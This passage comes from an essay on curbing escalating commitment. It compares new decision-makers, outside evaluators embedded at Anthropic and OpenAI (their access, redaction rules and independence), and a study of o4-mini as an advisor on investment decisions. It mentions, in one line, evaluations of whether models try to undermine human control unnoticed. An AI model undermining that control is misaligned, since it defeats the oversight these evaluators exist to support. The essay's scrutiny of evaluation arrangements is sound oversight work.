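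New directors can also be biased towards quitting. If they close a predecessor's programme in their first month, the predecessor gets the blame for the loss, but if they keep it for a year, they share the blame. By then they also have their own decisions to defend, so even a good successor may be only a temporary solution. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of two experiments, and FORRT classes their results overall as mixed. A board that wants a fresh judgment could ask someone with no stated view of the strategy to make one decision, then bring in someone else for the next.

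### Evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", much the same thing as motivated reading. How well it protects depends on who appoints the reviewers, what they can see, and who can edit or delay their report. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several possible publication arrangements. The least restrictive lets evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is released, while one of the most restrictive has the company review the report and publish it itself.

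Two companies announced new arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions with their reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee.

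A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more details of Apollo's.

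| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what belongs in each | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
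| Further limits | Anthropic has no veto over findings | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No publishing on models OpenAI uses only internally |

The companies chose these reviewers, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can ask for more access, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If it disagrees with OpenAI, Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This may matter more than publication when a policy is failing, because the committee can press the company's managers about findings that the public never sees.

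Critics thought OpenAI had promised more, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

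### What the evaluators could find out

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic illustrates what reviewers can do inside a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team could then compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," a qualification that outside readers could not have found in the public version.

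Reviewers can also get a company to correct its reasoning. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR published an updated review alongside the original and explained the differences in an appendix. This let readers see what had changed, which they usually can't do when a company quietly edits a document.

Redactions limit how much of this the public can check. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed from the assessment had several plausible interpretations, though METR had the right to say when a conclusion depended on redacted material. On 4 December 2026, Byrne (2026), who chairs a business committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic after the company declined to give him the unredacted report. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but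 asked for a confidential copy within a week. If Anthropic refuses to give a parliamentary committee even a confidential copy, the comparison with bank examiners will look weak, because examiners work for a public authority.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison altogether, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. However, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might have crossed its own threshold, which a reviewer beholden to the company would have been unlikely to do. METR also has other backers, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But that funding doesn't replace access,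 and an evaluator that expects to be invited back has some reason to choose its words carefully.

A more basic limit is that these reviewers mostly examine models. If Anthropic were failing at one of its aims, persuading other companies to adopt similar safeguards, METR could test every Anthropic model without finding out. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI all concern whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Good answers to all four would not show whether OpenAI should let itself adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system. Amodei did ask for evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, but such checks would not show whether those commitments still do any good.

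Even on risk, reviewers may have little to check against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Criteria set in advance would help here too, because a reviewer can compare a written prediction from 2024 with what happened, but has to rely on judgment if the company recorded only a general hope.

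An outsider reviewing a strategy would need the original theory of change, minutes of the meetings where leaders discussed the alternatives, and permission to question whether the strategy should continue. Evaluators with that access at Anthropic could have examined why the company dropped its pause commitment. A small nonprofit could do something similar by giving one outsider a week with its files, as long as the board or a funder picks the person and the director can't edit the report.

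### Language models as second readers

An organization without money for a reviewer may ask an AI system to read its plans. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on Staw's investment task in 6,500 trials. When the model decided alone, it did the opposite of what Staw reported. After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million to a division it had chosen itself, and $5.18 million to one that a predecessor had chosen. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases.

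The model behaved very differently in other arrangements, escalating in 99.2 percent of trials when two copies discussed the decision as equals and in 46.2 percent when one copy decided and the other only advised. In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. It gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so some of this may have been a sensible response to the character's incentives.

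After bad results, the model never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into the same division, which is encouraging. But it endorsed plans to move the money elsewhere in only 12.6 percent of cases, compared with 85.8 percent after good results, when there was less reason to move it. Either the model gave odd advice or the researchers' measure did not capture its advice accurately. Staw's famous case may also have been in the model's training data, and newer models could behave differently.

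For now, the study supports some simple precautions. An organization can give the model the evidence without saying who chose the project or what the leadership hopes to hear. It can ask for several answers separately, so that copies of the model don't influence each other toward agreement. It should also include a few old projects whose outcomes it knows but the model doesn't, to check whether the model's advice would have been good.

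### How the devices compare

| Device | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Postmortem | Two meta-analyses with sizeable average gains, mostly on tasks people repeat | Leaders who chose a strategy often control the review of it |
| Public mistakes page | Individual examples | Strategic errors tend to appear after the organization has moved on |
| New decision-maker | Conditional support from Barton and colleagues, mixed results from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt | The successor may prefer the same course |
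| Outside reviewer | Cases such as METR's reviews of Anthropic | The company controls access and redactions |
| Language model as second reader | One study of one 2025 model | Advice changes with the role the model plays |
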